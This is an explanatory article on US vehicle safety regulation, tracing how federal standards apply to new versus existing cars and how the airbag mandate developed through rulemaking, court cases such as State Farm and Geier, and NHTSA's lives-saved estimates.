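# Requiring safety technology on cars: airbags, fuel-economy standards, and the rules for new and existing vehicles

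## What does a vehicle safety standard require, and of which cars?

Motor vehicle safety standards are government rules on how well a car, truck or bus must protect people, by helping drivers avoid crashes and limiting injuries when crashes happen. Under these rules, seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control (which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid) became ordinary equipment. Separate fuel-economy rules, which date from 1975 in the United States, pushed carmakers to sell vehicles that burn less fuel. Nearly all of these rules are new-vehicle standards, which a vehicle must meet when it leaves the factory or when its first owner buys it. Stricter standards adopted later do not apply to it. In-service rules, which apply to vehicles already on the road, are fewer and mostly concern upkeep. Governments have seldom ordered private owners to retrofit their cars (add equipment after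 the sale).

Automated driving now raises the same choice between new and existing cars. So far, governments have allowed it in stages but have not required it. How far the older rules can serve as a guide depends on what they legally required and who had to comply.

### The 1966 Act and its criteria

American vehicle safety standards are based on the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which Congress passed after road deaths rose in the 1950s and 1960s. The Act gave the Secretary of Commerce until January 31, 1967 to issue the first federal standards, based on existing safety standards, and another year to issue new and revised ones. The new Department of Transportation soon took over the task. In 1970, Congress set up the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now writes the standards (Congressional Research Service, *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking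 Process*, 2026). Each is a numbered Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS). FMVSS No. 208, for example, covers the protection of occupants in a crash.

Under the Act, every standard has to be practicable, serve a need for safety and set its requirements objectively. These criteria, now in the U.S. Code, have hardly changed since 1966. Practicability covers cost as well as engineering, and NHTSA must also consider whether a proposed standard is reasonable and appropriate for the particular type of vehicle. The need for safety means protection against "unreasonable risk", so the law does not aim to prevent every death. Safety is still the most important consideration. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, a dispute over one of the agency's rules, a federal appeals court repeated that safety was to be "the overriding consideration" in issuing standards.

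Objectivity has the most practical consequences of the three. NHTSA's (2020) *Notice Regarding the Applicability of NHTSA FMVSS Test Procedures to Certifying Manufacturers* cites a 1972 appeals court ruling, *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, under which compliance must be determined by measuring instruments rather than anyone's opinion. Two laboratories testing the same model should get the same result. A rule that cars be "reasonably safe" would therefore fail, as would a rule requiring a promising safety device that has no repeatable test yet.

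A federal standard is also only a minimum, so makers may exceed it. A maker whose car complies can still lose a lawsuit, because the Act expressly preserves liability under the common law.

To make a standard, NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes public comments, revises the text if needed and issues a final rule. The 1966 Act gave anyone whom a rule would harm about two months to challenge it in a federal appeals court. A rule takes effect between 180 days and one year after the agency issues it, unless the agency publishes reasons for choosing another date. The agency often chooses another date to allow for a phase-in, in which a rising share of each maker's new vehicles must comply every year.

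Much of the delay comes before the final rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had issued six, all after the legal deadline. NHTSA has cited the technical research it must finish before it can meet the statutory criteria. Members of Congress have also cited its limited resources. The agency had 554 employees in January 2026, down from 790 in 2024.

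### Performance requirements and design requirements

The Act defines a standard in terms of performance. In the No. 208 crash test, for example, a belted dummy with the build of an average man sits in a car that crashes at up to 35 miles per hour, and the readings from the dummy's instruments must stay within set limits, such as how far the chest is pushed in. Under this test alone, the maker can meet the limits with a softer front structure, a better belt, an airbag or a combination. A design requirement, by contrast, names the part. NHTSA's examples are the brake pedal required by No. 135 and the sun visor required by No. 201.

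An inspector can check a design requirement just by looking at the car, but the requirement ties carmakers to the technology available when it was written. A performance requirement leaves engineers free to find something cheaper or better, but it can still favour some designs, because its test may work only on certain kinds of car. The test for electronic stability control in Standard No. 126, for example, uses a machine to turn the steering wheel through a precise manoeuvre, so it can't be performed on a car without a steering wheel.

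That problem became real with automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the human watches the road and remains responsible. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that together do all of the driving, at least under stated conditions. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no human within its stated conditions, which might be one city in dry weather, and Level 5 has no such limits.

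In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA about a planned vehicle without a steering wheel or brake pedal. The agency replied in February 2016 that a maker could not validly certify a vehicle unless NHTSA could test it by the procedures in the standards. NHTSA withdrew that position in 2020, calling it a misreading of the Act. A maker that acts in good faith and with reasonable care may now certify a vehicle even if the agency cannot carry out the exact test. The change applied only to the tests, so if a standard required a brake pedal, a car still needed one or an exemption.

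### Self-certification and type approval

The Google episode arose from an unusual feature of the American system, in which no official approves a car before it goes on sale. Instead, the maker certifies that the vehicle meets every applicable standard and fixes a permanent label to it saying so. It may not do this if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading. The maker doesn't have to repeat the government's tests. NHTSA accepts simulations or engineering analyses, provided the car would pass if the agency tested it. A small manufacturer may not have to make the same effort as a large one. NHTSA checks afterwards, typically by buying and testing new cars that makers have already certified. If a car fails, the maker has to recall the vehicles it has sold.

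In the European Union, a public authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) governs the approval and marketing of all new vehicles. A maker applies to the approval authority of one member state with drawings and data, and may not apply to a second authority for the same type. The authority issues a certificate for the type, which in practice means a model or a family of closely related versions. The maker then supplies a certificate of conformity with each car of that type it builds.

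The American and European systems overlap in practice. An American maker runs crash tests long before it certifies a car, and European authorities also check vehicles after approval, though these later checks can be few. According to the VDA, the German car industry's association, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority planned to inspect 70 vehicles a year in the medium term and 200 in the long term. The main difference is who carries the risk of a mistake. A European maker learns before launch whether the authority accepts its design, while an American maker can launch without waiting for approval but may discover years later that it has to repair every car.

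Type approval also explains why European rules usually come with two dates. From the first date, authorities refuse to approve new types without the required equipment, but models already approved can stay on sale. From the second, commonly about two years later, every new car must comply, even if its design is older. The EU, for example, required intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the speed limit, on new types from July 2022 and on all new cars from July 2024. The interval saves makers from re-engineering a model near the end of its production run. An American phase-in serves much the same purpose, but it requires a share of each maker's output to comply instead of treating new and old designs differently. Neither approach applies to cars already in private hands.

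### The line between new and existing cars

Section 30112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, reprinted in NHTSA's compilation of the statute, *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), draws that line. It bans the manufacture, sale or import of vehicles that do not comply with the standards, but limits the ban in two ways.

The ban covers only vehicles "manufactured on or after the date" on which a standard takes effect, a point NHTSA repeated in 1994 when the Illinois transport department asked about new rules for bus exits. If a standard takes effect on September 1, a dealer can still lawfully sell a new car in December without the required equipment if it was built on August 31.

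The other limit is the first retail purchase. Once somebody has bought the car in good faith for a purpose other than resale, the ban no longer applies to later sales. The owner may sell it to a neighbour or trade it in, and the dealer may sell it again, even if the car no longer meets the standards it met when new. Section 30112 does not, for example, prevent the sale of a used car whose airbag inflated in an earlier crash and which nobody has refitted with another. (Imports are an exception. A used car from abroad generally has to comply or be capable of alteration to comply, unless it is at least 25 years old.)

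Congress closed part of this gap in 1974 with what is now section 30122 of the U.S. Code, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*. A manufacturer, distributor, dealer or repair business may not knowingly disable equipment that a maker installed to meet a standard. Congress added rental companies to the list in 2015, but owners are not on it. In a 2002 letter to a firm that adapted vehicles for disabled people, NHTSA explained that a business may not take a car out of compliance even on the owner's instructions, apart from certain exemptions for disability. NHTSA added that individuals who alter their own cars do not break the federal rule, although they may break a state one.

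For example, the glass a driver needs to see through must let in at least 70 percent of the light. NHTSA has told a maker of tinting film that no manufacturer or dealer may put the film on a new car without certifying that the glass still meets that figure. After the sale, a tinting shop may not darken the same window below 70 percent, but federal law does not stop owners from doing so themselves. Section 30122 therefore bars only businesses from reducing the level of safety a car had when new, and it does not require anyone to raise that level.

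### Who governs cars in use

One provision of the 1966 Act directly addressed used cars. It called for a study of state inspection within a year and, within a year of the study, uniform federal safety standards "applicable to all used motor vehicles". Section 30126 of the U.S. Code still contains that instruction. Its broad wording suggests that Congress thought the federal government could regulate used cars.

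The timetable in the Act pointed to 1968 at the latest, but the standards for cars and light trucks date from September 1973. They appear in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, as *Vehicle in Use Inspection Standards*. They cover brakes, steering, suspension, tires and wheels, but not seat belts or airbags. A car should be able to stop within 25 feet from 20 miles per hour, and its tires should have at least 2/32 of an inch of tread. Inspectors are to check the brake warning lamp only "if part of a vehicle's original equipment", so a car built before the lamp became compulsory can pass without one. The standards are a model for state inspection programs and, by their own terms, place no requirement on anyone.

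Regulation of private cars already in use is therefore largely left to the states, which register them and decide whether and how to inspect them. Several states require no periodic safety inspection. The states have much less freedom over new cars. Where a federal standard is in force, a state's own standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical to it, so California cannot require a stricter crash test than Ohio. However, a state, a city or the federal government may require higher performance in the vehicles it buys for its own use.

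A separate federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), regulates the companies that operate commercial trucks and buses. Its rules incorporate many of NHTSA's standards. According to FMCSA (2005), carriers must make sure their vehicles have the safety devices that NHTSA required when those vehicles were new, and must keep the devices working. Annual inspections and roadside checks help enforce these duties, which last for the vehicle's life. Federal law places no such continuing duty on the owner of a family car.

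A vehicle usually has to meet the safety standards in force when it was made. For example, NHTSA tightened its requirements for bus emergency exits in a rule that took effect in September 1994. Under FMCSA's guidance *Emergency exits for buses* (2020), an older bus must meet the requirements in force when it was made, but its operator may upgrade it. The statute does allow the Secretary of Transportation to set a higher standard for commercial vehicles after manufacture than the one they originally had to meet.

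### Reasons for sparing existing cars

People usually cite cost first as the reason for exempting existing cars from new requirements. Engineers design a new car around its airbag, but adding one to an old car could mean new sensors, a new steering wheel and a new dashboard, as well as crash tests to check that the bag inflates at the right moment in that particular body. Somebody would have to do this for each old model, including those whose makers have gone out of business. The owner would pay more than a new-car buyer and get fewer years of protection. The argument is strong when the equipment depends on the vehicle's structure, but it does not justify exempting existing cars from every new requirement, because a mechanic can bolt on a reflector or a lamp in twenty minutes.

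A second argument is that it's unfair to owners, who bought a legal car at a price that reflected its legality, if a later rule could make it expensive to keep or impossible to drive. Owners of older cars also tend to have less money. However, states already prohibit driving with worn tires or bad brakes, whatever the owner expected, because other people are at risk too. That comparison is limited, because hardly any buyer can foresee an unwritten standard the way any buyer can foresee that tires will wear out. The fairness argument seems most persuasive where the equipment mainly protects the owner and the government doesn't help pay for it.

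Standards are also easier to enforce for new vehicles. They bind a fairly small number of manufacturers, which employ engineers, keep test records and have a great deal to lose from a recall. The United States has well over 250 million registered vehicles, and an agency with a staff of 554 cannot inspect them. A federal order to private owners would have to work through the states, which deal with owners at registration but often never look at the car. Trucking and bus companies are easier to supervise because there are far fewer of them and they already have to keep maintenance records and pass annual inspections. They can also treat new equipment as a business expense. These differences may be part of why Congress explicitly authorized raising standards for commercial vehicles after manufacture but wrote nothing so definite for private cars.

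## How did airbags become compulsory?

New-vehicle standards can be hard to adopt even though they bind only carmakers and leave existing cars alone. The Department of Transportation first proposed in 1969 that new cars should protect occupants without any action on their part, but the law did not require airbags in every new passenger car until September 1997. In between, successive administrations repeatedly rewrote Standard No. 208, the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court's opinion on one of these reversals, Justice Byron White counted about 60 notices through which the government had imposed, amended, rescinded and reimposed the requirement, then rescinded it again.

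### From seat belts to passive restraints

The 1967 version of Standard 208 required only that carmakers install seat belts, and most people did not wear them. In surveys for NHTSA, 20 to 40 percent of the public opposed wearing belts, but a larger group forgot them or found them a nuisance. The department therefore turned to passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant.

The two main kinds of passive restraint were airbags and automatic belts. An airbag is a fabric cushion that fills with gas in a crash and then quickly deflates, so that the driver can steer or get out. It generally inflates in a crash about as severe as hitting a barrier at 12 miles per hour, according to the Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), the rule that finally put passive restraints into ordinary cars. An automatic belt runs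 from between the front seats to the door, so it moves into place around the occupant when the door closes.

The airbag was older than the agency. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history by a former officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, dates the first patent application for a car airbag to August 1952. When the department made its 1969 proposal, officials assumed that passive protection meant airbags. The 1970 version of the rule allowed other methods, but no other technology could yet meet it. In 1971 the agency noticed that some belt designs seemed able to pass, and it added a section on automatic belts. It considered them as effective as airbags, and the design it approved at the time could not be detached.

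In 1972 the agency ruled that cars built after August 15, 1975 would need passive protection for everyone in the front seat. For the two years before that, makers could choose between passive restraints and lap and shoulder belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the occupants had buckled up.

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an importers' association had meanwhile challenged the standard in court. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision to require passive restraints because substantial evidence supported it, but rejected the test. The standard defined the crash dummy by citing an engineering society's recommended practice, and the court found that description not objective enough for the 1966 Act, as it explained in a later case that Ford brought. The court struck out the paragraph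 describing the dummy and told the agency to write a better one.

The ruling upheld the government's power to require passive restraints, but it still helped the carmakers. The requirement was not technically in effect without a valid test, and by the time the agency could fix the test, the interlock had changed the politics of the issue.

### The ignition interlock

Most makers chose the interlock for the cars they built from August 1973. Drivers hated it because, unlike an airbag, which stays out of sight unless there is a crash, they had to deal with it on every trip, even when just moving the car out of the garage. In 1974 Congress amended the Act so that no safety standard could require an interlock or accept one as a means of compliance. The ban also covered buzzers that sounded continuously until people fastened their belts. Makers could still install an interlock voluntarily, and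 Volkswagen later did.

Congress also gave itself a veto over any future standard that allowed carmakers to comply with something other than seat belts. The department would have to submit such a standard to Congress, and the two houses could reject it by resolution.

The ban also loosened the rules for automatic belts, though this received less attention at the time. In April 1974 NHTSA had agreed to a manufacturer's suggestion that these belts could have an ordinary latch, so that people could free themselves after a crash. Because a latch also lets people unhook the belt for good, the agency allowed it only on cars with an interlock and a warning buzzer. When Congress prohibited both, NHTSA removed those conditions but still allowed the latch. A maker could then satisfy a passive-restraint requirement with a belt that its customers could disconnect once and never use again.

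### Coleman's demonstration and Adams's mandate

By then the agency had moved the deadline to August 1976. That June, Secretary of Transportation William Coleman reopened the question, and in December he suspended the requirement. He accepted that passive restraints were technically and economically feasible, but he worried that the public would resist them as it had resisted the interlock.

Few Americans had experience with airbags. General Motors had built roughly 11,000 cars with them before dropping the option in 1976, and Ford had installed them in 831 Mercurys. Coleman therefore proposed a demonstration involving up to 500,000 cars. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) records the agreements he negotiated in January 1977. General Motors would build 300,000 cars with airbags, Ford 140,000 and Mercedes-Benz 900, while Volkswagen would supply at least 125,000 with automatic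 belts. Buyers would pay about $100 extra for airbags across the front seat, or $50 for the driver's alone. Allstate, Nationwide and Volkswagen's own insurance company promised 30 percent off the premium for medical coverage.

The demonstration program might have shown whether buyers would accept airbags, but it never ran. Coleman left office when the administration changed, and his successor, Brock Adams, thought a demonstration unnecessary. NHTSA now estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1977 Adams issued a new mandate that covered large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984. The carmakers then abandoned their agreements, which no longer bound them if the government required passive restraints.

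Two groups challenged Adams's rule in court. One argued that the department had too little evidence and had ignored the public's likely reaction, while the other argued that it had no good reason to give carmakers so long to comply. The court upheld the rule in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979). Congress did not use its veto, but in 1979 a large majority of the House voted to deny NHTSA money to administer the standard unless buyers could choose ordinary belts instead.

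### The 1981 rescission

Adams had let carmakers choose the device, and NHTSA had assumed they would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in 40 percent. By 1981 the carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent. Most of these belts would have the latch kept from 1974.

A new administration had taken office in January of that year, when the car industry was in financial trouble. Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rule in February, postponed the first deadline in April and rescinded the requirement in October. The agency did not dispute that airbags worked, but it argued that people would unhook automatic belts, which would then take as much deliberate effort to use as ordinary ones. It said it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use, while compliance would cost about $1 billion. It also feared that buyers who paid for a useless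 device would turn against safety regulation.

On its own, this was a reasonable objection to detachable belts. But carmakers had chosen those belts from the list of permitted devices, and the government was now using their choice of the cheapest and weakest option as its reason for not requiring any device.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected the rescission

The large car insurer State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued. A federal appeals court ruled for them in 1982, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*.

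The makers' association argued that withdrawing a rule resembles declining to adopt one, which courts seldom question. White rejected this because the 1966 Act subjects orders "revoking" a standard to the same review as orders "establishing" one. A court must set aside either kind if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's, but the agency must examine the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between its findings and its decision.

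The agency had failed to do this for airbags. Standard 208 permitted either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and NHTSA had found that one type of automatic belt, the detachable kind, would not deliver the expected benefits. White reasoned that this finding justified, at most, removing detachable belts from the permitted devices. The finding was no reason to doubt airbags, whose technology NHTSA had again called sound in its October 1981 analysis. The logical response might have been to require airbags. The agency could have decided against that, but it had to consider the option and explain its decision, and "not one sentence" of its statement had discussed an airbags-only rule.

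In court, defenders of the rescission offered explanations such as the difficulty of putting airbags in small cars and the danger of a public backlash. White refused to consider them, because a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The defenders also objected that no agency can examine every conceivable alternative. White agreed, but airbags were already an approved way to meet the existing standard, and in 1977 the agency had judged them effective and worth the cost.

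All nine justices accepted this part of the opinion, but they split five to four over detachable belts, where the evidence was less clear. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with detachable automatic belts and a voluntary interlock, and 84 percent of people in them wore belts, compared with 34 percent in Rabbits with manual belts. General Motors had sold a few thousand Chevettes with a similar system, and belt use in them was 72 percent, compared with 34 percent in Chevettes with manual belts. NHTSA replied that the interlock had produced the difference and that the people who bought these cars were unusual.

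Figures for the 1980 Chevette could not settle how many people would wear the automatic belts most makers were planning, although they seem at first to refute the agency. The car had no interlock, yet 70 percent of people in Chevettes with the automatic belt wore it, compared with 31 percent in those with manual belts. However, the Department of Transportation later described an automatic belt on some 1980 Chevettes that an occupant could unhook from the door but could not pull free of a ring beside the seat. This made it much harder to disable than the planned belts.

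The majority let NHTSA discount the surveys but said it had overlooked inertia. An automatic belt protects people who would forget to fasten a manual one, and it keeps protecting them until they deliberately disconnect it. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the agency's explanation adequate and added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and public resistance differently from the previous one.

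The Court sent the rule back to NHTSA for further consideration but did not order anyone to install airbags. NHTSA could still have abandoned the rule with a better explanation, but that explanation would have had to address airbags directly, and the agency had repeatedly said in the record that they worked.

### The makers' case and the insurers' case

The decision fell to Lewis's successor, Elizabeth Dole. Her department asked the public 91 questions, held hearings in three cities and received more than 7,800 comments.

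Carmakers opposed the airbag requirement even though Ford and General Motors had helped to develop the device. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) lists their main objections as cost, product liability claims, the existence of cheaper alternatives, and doubts about reliability. They also thought they could beat the regulation, so they had little reason to prepare for it.

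Cost was a serious objection to airbags. In 1984 NHTSA estimated that, at high production volumes, automatic belts would add about $40 to the price of a car, a driver's airbag $220 and airbags across the front $320. Replacing the bags after a crash might cost $800, and some owners might not bother. Abeles and colleagues found that the industry tended to overestimate future airbag costs, sometimes deliberately, by assuming small production runs. Government and advocacy groups often underestimated them.

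Carmakers also pointed out that lap and shoulder belts protected people better than airbags did, if people wore them. NHTSA largely agreed, estimating that a manual lap and shoulder belt cut the wearer's risk of death by 40 to 50 percent, and an airbag alone by 20 to 40 percent. The two together cut it by 45 to 55 percent. But only about one front-seat occupant in eight wore a belt.

Carmakers were pessimistic about automatic belts. Chrysler expected them to raise belt use by less than 10 percentage points, and General Motors thought use would fall back almost to the old level once people disconnected them. Carmakers generally believed that customers would find ways around even belts without a latch. Others were more hopeful, including the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who predicted a rise of 33 points. Nobody had data on how drivers across a whole country would use automatic belts they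 had not chosen.

Insurers had a financial interest in airbags because they pay for injuries. They had offered discounts for Coleman's demonstration and had financed the lawsuit that revived the rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body on whose board Albaum sat for 18 years, was a leading advocate of airbags.

Yet NHTSA calculated that insurance savings alone would not pay for the equipment. Over a car's life, airbags across the front seat would cost its owner $364, including extra fuel to carry their weight. They would reduce insurance premiums by $76 to $158, after allowing for the higher cost of repairing cars whose bags had inflated. Automatic belts would pay for themselves once usage reached somewhere between 32 and 44 percent. The financial case for airbags therefore depended on benefits not reflected in premiums, such as the earnings of people who would otherwise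 have died. The agency estimated that airbags could save 3,780 to 8,630 lives a year, even if nobody in those cars wore a belt.

### Dole's compromise

In July 1984, Dole announced her rule, which required passive restraints, but not specifically airbags. Each maker had to install passive restraints in 10 percent of the cars it built in the year from September 1, 1986, 25 percent the next year, 40 percent the year after that, and every car built from September 1, 1989.

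The department had considered requiring airbags in all cars, but it feared a backlash if they were the only permitted device, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Airbags had attracted more public comments than any other restraint, and the most heated ones. Officials also knew that an inflating airbag might injure a child sitting too close to it in a small car. Allowing a mixture of devices would let them compare results on the road, and phasing in the requirement would give carmakers time to improve airbags and lower their cost.

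Dole still wanted to avoid another industry-wide switch to cheap belts, so during the first three years her rule gave extra credit for cars that protected the driver without an automatic belt. An airbag was the obvious way to earn it, although General Motors was also working on "passive interiors", which relied on padding and changes to the car's structure.

Under the same rule, the department would cancel the passive-restraint requirement if, before April 1, 1989, states covering two-thirds of the US population passed suitable laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Albaum calls this clause the "trapdoor". The Supreme Court later described the threshold as two-thirds of the states, but it was based on population.

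The department reasoned that belt laws would save lives sooner and at almost no extra cost. Passive restraints could protect only people in newly built cars, whereas a belt law applied at once to the belts already in older cars. NHTSA estimated that laws covering 67 percent of the population would save 1,900 to 2,410 lives a year if they raised belt use to 40 percent, and roughly twice as many if they raised it to 70 percent.

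The clause gave carmakers a strong reason to support belt laws. It also put airbag advocates in an awkward position, because each new state law could save lives but also bring the airbag rule closer to ending. The states did not reach the threshold with qualifying laws, so the requirement stayed. A legal challenge did not stop it either. According to a Justice Department brief, a federal appeals court issued its decision on the 1984 rule on September 18, 1986, less than three weeks after the phase-in had begun.

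### How one maker could comply

NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2008), a later edition that still contains the old schedule, gives the exact credit. A car counted as 1.5 vehicles if it protected the driver automatically without any type of seat belt and protected the front passenger automatically by any means, including an automatic belt. A car with a driver's airbag but an ordinary manual belt for the passenger counted as one vehicle.

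Suppose a maker builds 300,000 cars every year. In the first year it needs credit for 10 percent of them, or 30,000. It can put automatic belts in 30,000 cars, or build 20,000 cars that qualify for the extra credit, because 20,000 × 1.5 = 30,000. It can also combine the two, such as 10,000 airbag cars (worth 15,000) and 15,000 cars with automatic belts. The table shows the minimum number of cars for each of the first two options.

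| Cars built in the year from | Share required | Cars needed with automatic belts only | Cars needed with the 1.5 credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 1986 | 10% | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| September 1, 1987 | 25% | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| September 1, 1988 | 40% | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| September 1, 1989 | 100% | 300,000 | 300,000 |

The credit, which counted one car as one and a half, ended with the phase-in because makers then had to equip every car. Until August 1993, however, a car with a driver's airbag and a manual passenger belt still complied, so makers could leave the passenger side for later.

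The rule also let a maker apply the percentage to either its current production or its average over the previous three years. If our maker had averaged 270,000 cars, it would need credit for 27,000 in the first year. A maker could also count complying cars from as early as September 1985, provided it counted each car only once. If it equipped 10,000 cars with automatic belts ahead of schedule, it would have 10,000 fewer to equip later.

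Even with the credit, airbags cost a maker far more than automatic belts. At NHTSA's prices, 30,000 sets of automatic belts would cost $1.2 million, while the 20,000 sets of front airbags that earned the same credit would cost $6.4 million. That is $40 per unit of credit for belts and about $213 for airbags. The credit reduced the cost disadvantage of airbags, but a maker also had to believe that buyers would pay for them.

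The credit could also improve safety, even though it reduced the number of cars with passive restraints. NHTSA estimated that if all makers used airbags in the first year, those cars would save 250 to 570 lives over their time on the road, assuming nobody in them wore a belt. The larger number of cars with automatic belts would save 50 to 100 lives if 20 percent of people used the belts, and 500 to 750 if 70 percent did. Airbags were the less risky choice because the government did not know how many people would leave the belts connected.

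### How the 1991 act ended the choice

Buyers liked airbags. Mercedes-Benz began offering them in the United States in the 1984 model year, and Abeles and colleagues found that Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler gained a reputation for safety that helped their wider marketing. Costs fell sharply as production grew. According to Albaum, customers preferred airbags to automatic belts because they believed airbags were safer, and the industry dropped its opposition in the early 1990s, once carmakers saw that driver's airbags sold cars.

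The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 then turned the passive-restraint rule into an airbag requirement. NHTSA amended Standard 208 to require airbags for the driver and right front passenger in at least 95 percent of the passenger cars each maker built in the year beginning September 1, 1996. All passenger cars built from September 1, 1997, the start of the 1998 model year, had to have them. The same seats also had to have ordinary lap and shoulder belts, so an automatic belt could no longer replace an airbag.

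Standard 208 had begun as a design requirement for belts and had become a performance requirement that makers could meet in several ways. Now it combined the two, because the dummy's readings still had to stay within the limits and the law also required airbags specifically. Congress had settled whether to require airbags in particular, a question NHTSA ignored in 1981. The change gave the requirement firmer legal protection, because an agency can rescind its own rule with an adequate explanation but can't repeal a statute.

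By then makers had little reason to fight the act, which mostly made permanent a shift to airbags that was already under way in the market. It also bound any maker that might have preferred to save money by leaving airbags out of its cheapest models. The airbags of the 1990s killed some children and small adults, which soon forced NHTSA to revise the standard again.

### Lawsuits over cars without airbags

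The phase-in had legal consequences long after it ended. In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her lap and shoulder belts, but the car had no airbag. Honda had met its 10 percent quota for 1987 with other models. Geier and her parents sued under District of Columbia law, arguing that Honda was negligent in designing the car without a driver's airbag.

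The 1966 Act bars state standards that differ from federal ones but preserves liability under common law, and these provisions seemed to conflict. In *Geier*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the ban applied to state statutes and regulations and did not by itself block injury suits. A suit was still blocked if it would obstruct the purpose of the federal rule.

The outcome therefore depended on the purpose of Dole's rule. If it set only a minimum, a state court could demand more. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, concluded that the department had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually. The suit could not proceed because a legal duty to put airbags in every car like Geier's would have applied to a maker's whole output in 1987, when the federal rule required passive restraints of any kind in only a tenth of it.

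Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that letting state courts decide whether a car needed an airbag would not have frustrated the department's aims, because the rule set no upper limit on airbags and gave extra credit for them. Breyer answered that a limit would have been pointless, since the danger was that makers would install too few. Stevens seems right that the department would have welcomed more airbags in 1987. But the department had also deliberately chosen a slow start to avoid a repeat of the interlock, and a duty to equip every car at once is hard to reconcile with that choice.

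In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed its *Geier* ruling. Standard 208 had let makers choose between a lap belt and a lap and shoulder belt for one of the rear seats, and Mazda had installed a lap belt. The Regulatory Review's *Federal Regulation Does Not Pre-empt Tort Claim* explains that the justices decided by eight votes to none that a suit over that choice could go ahead. As in *Geier*, the standard gave the maker an option, but this time the Court found that preserving the option was not a significant aim of the regulation. James Beck noted on SCOTUSblog that the government, which had supported Honda's argument in *Geier*, did not support Mazda's. After *Williamson*, a maker that wants to defeat such a lawsuit has to show that the regulator had an important reason for keeping the choice open, not merely that a federal standard allowed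 its design.

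## Did the airbag mandate save lives, and what harm did it do?

NHTSA has to estimate how many lives airbags have saved, because nobody can tell whether a particular survivor would have died without an airbag. It first measures how much an airbag lowers the risk of dying in a serious crash, and then calculates how many more people would have died without airbags.

### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

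*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a NHTSA report (Kahane 2015), describes a way to measure the effect of airbags by comparing drivers with front passengers. For several years, many models had an airbag only for the driver. Both people go through the same crash, so passenger deaths give a baseline for driver deaths. Comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags would be misleading, because the cars with airbags are newer and better in other ways.

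NHTSA applied this method to fatal crashes from 1986 to 2000. In cars without airbags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.932. In cars with only a driver's airbag, 3,654 drivers and 4,420 front passengers died, a ratio of 0.827. The airbag therefore cut the driver's risk of death by 1 − 0.827/0.932, or about 11 percent. A second method compared frontal crashes with other crashes, in which frontal airbags do little, and it produced an estimate of 13 percent. NHTSA settled on 12 percent for all crashes. Its estimate for purely frontal crashes was 29 percent.

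The second step works backwards from the deaths. Suppose 10,000 unbelted people have crashes that would kill them without an airbag. NHTSA rates airbags as 14 percent effective for unbelted people, so 1,400 of them live and 8,600 die. The agency can count only the 8,600. Glassbrenner and Starnes (2009), in *Lives Saved Calculations for Seat Belts and Frontal Air Bags*, give the formula, in which *e* is the effectiveness:

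lives saved = deaths × *e* / (1 − *e*) = 8,600 × 0.14 / 0.86 = 1,400

The airbag adds less for people who wear belts. A lap and shoulder belt saves 48 of every 100 car drivers who would otherwise die. The airbag then saves 11 percent of the remaining 52, or about six more, for a total of 54.

These calculations rely on records of fatal crashes, which leave out any crash in which a device saved everyone. Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, avoided this problem by using only crashes in which someone in a different vehicle died, since those stay in the records whether or not the device worked. He found seat belts more effective than in most earlier estimates and airbags less effective. NHTSA's airbag totals may therefore be somewhat high.

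### Airbags, belts and the totals

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1987 to 2017. Seat belts saved far more, and *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (NHTSA, 2019) credits them with 14,955 lives in 2017, compared with 2,790 for airbags. Another 2,549 people would have lived that year if everyone in a fatal crash had buckled up, nearly as many as airbags saved. Belts also cost much less per life saved. Levitt put the figure at about $30,000 for belts and $1.6 million for airbags, if his results hold for all crashes.

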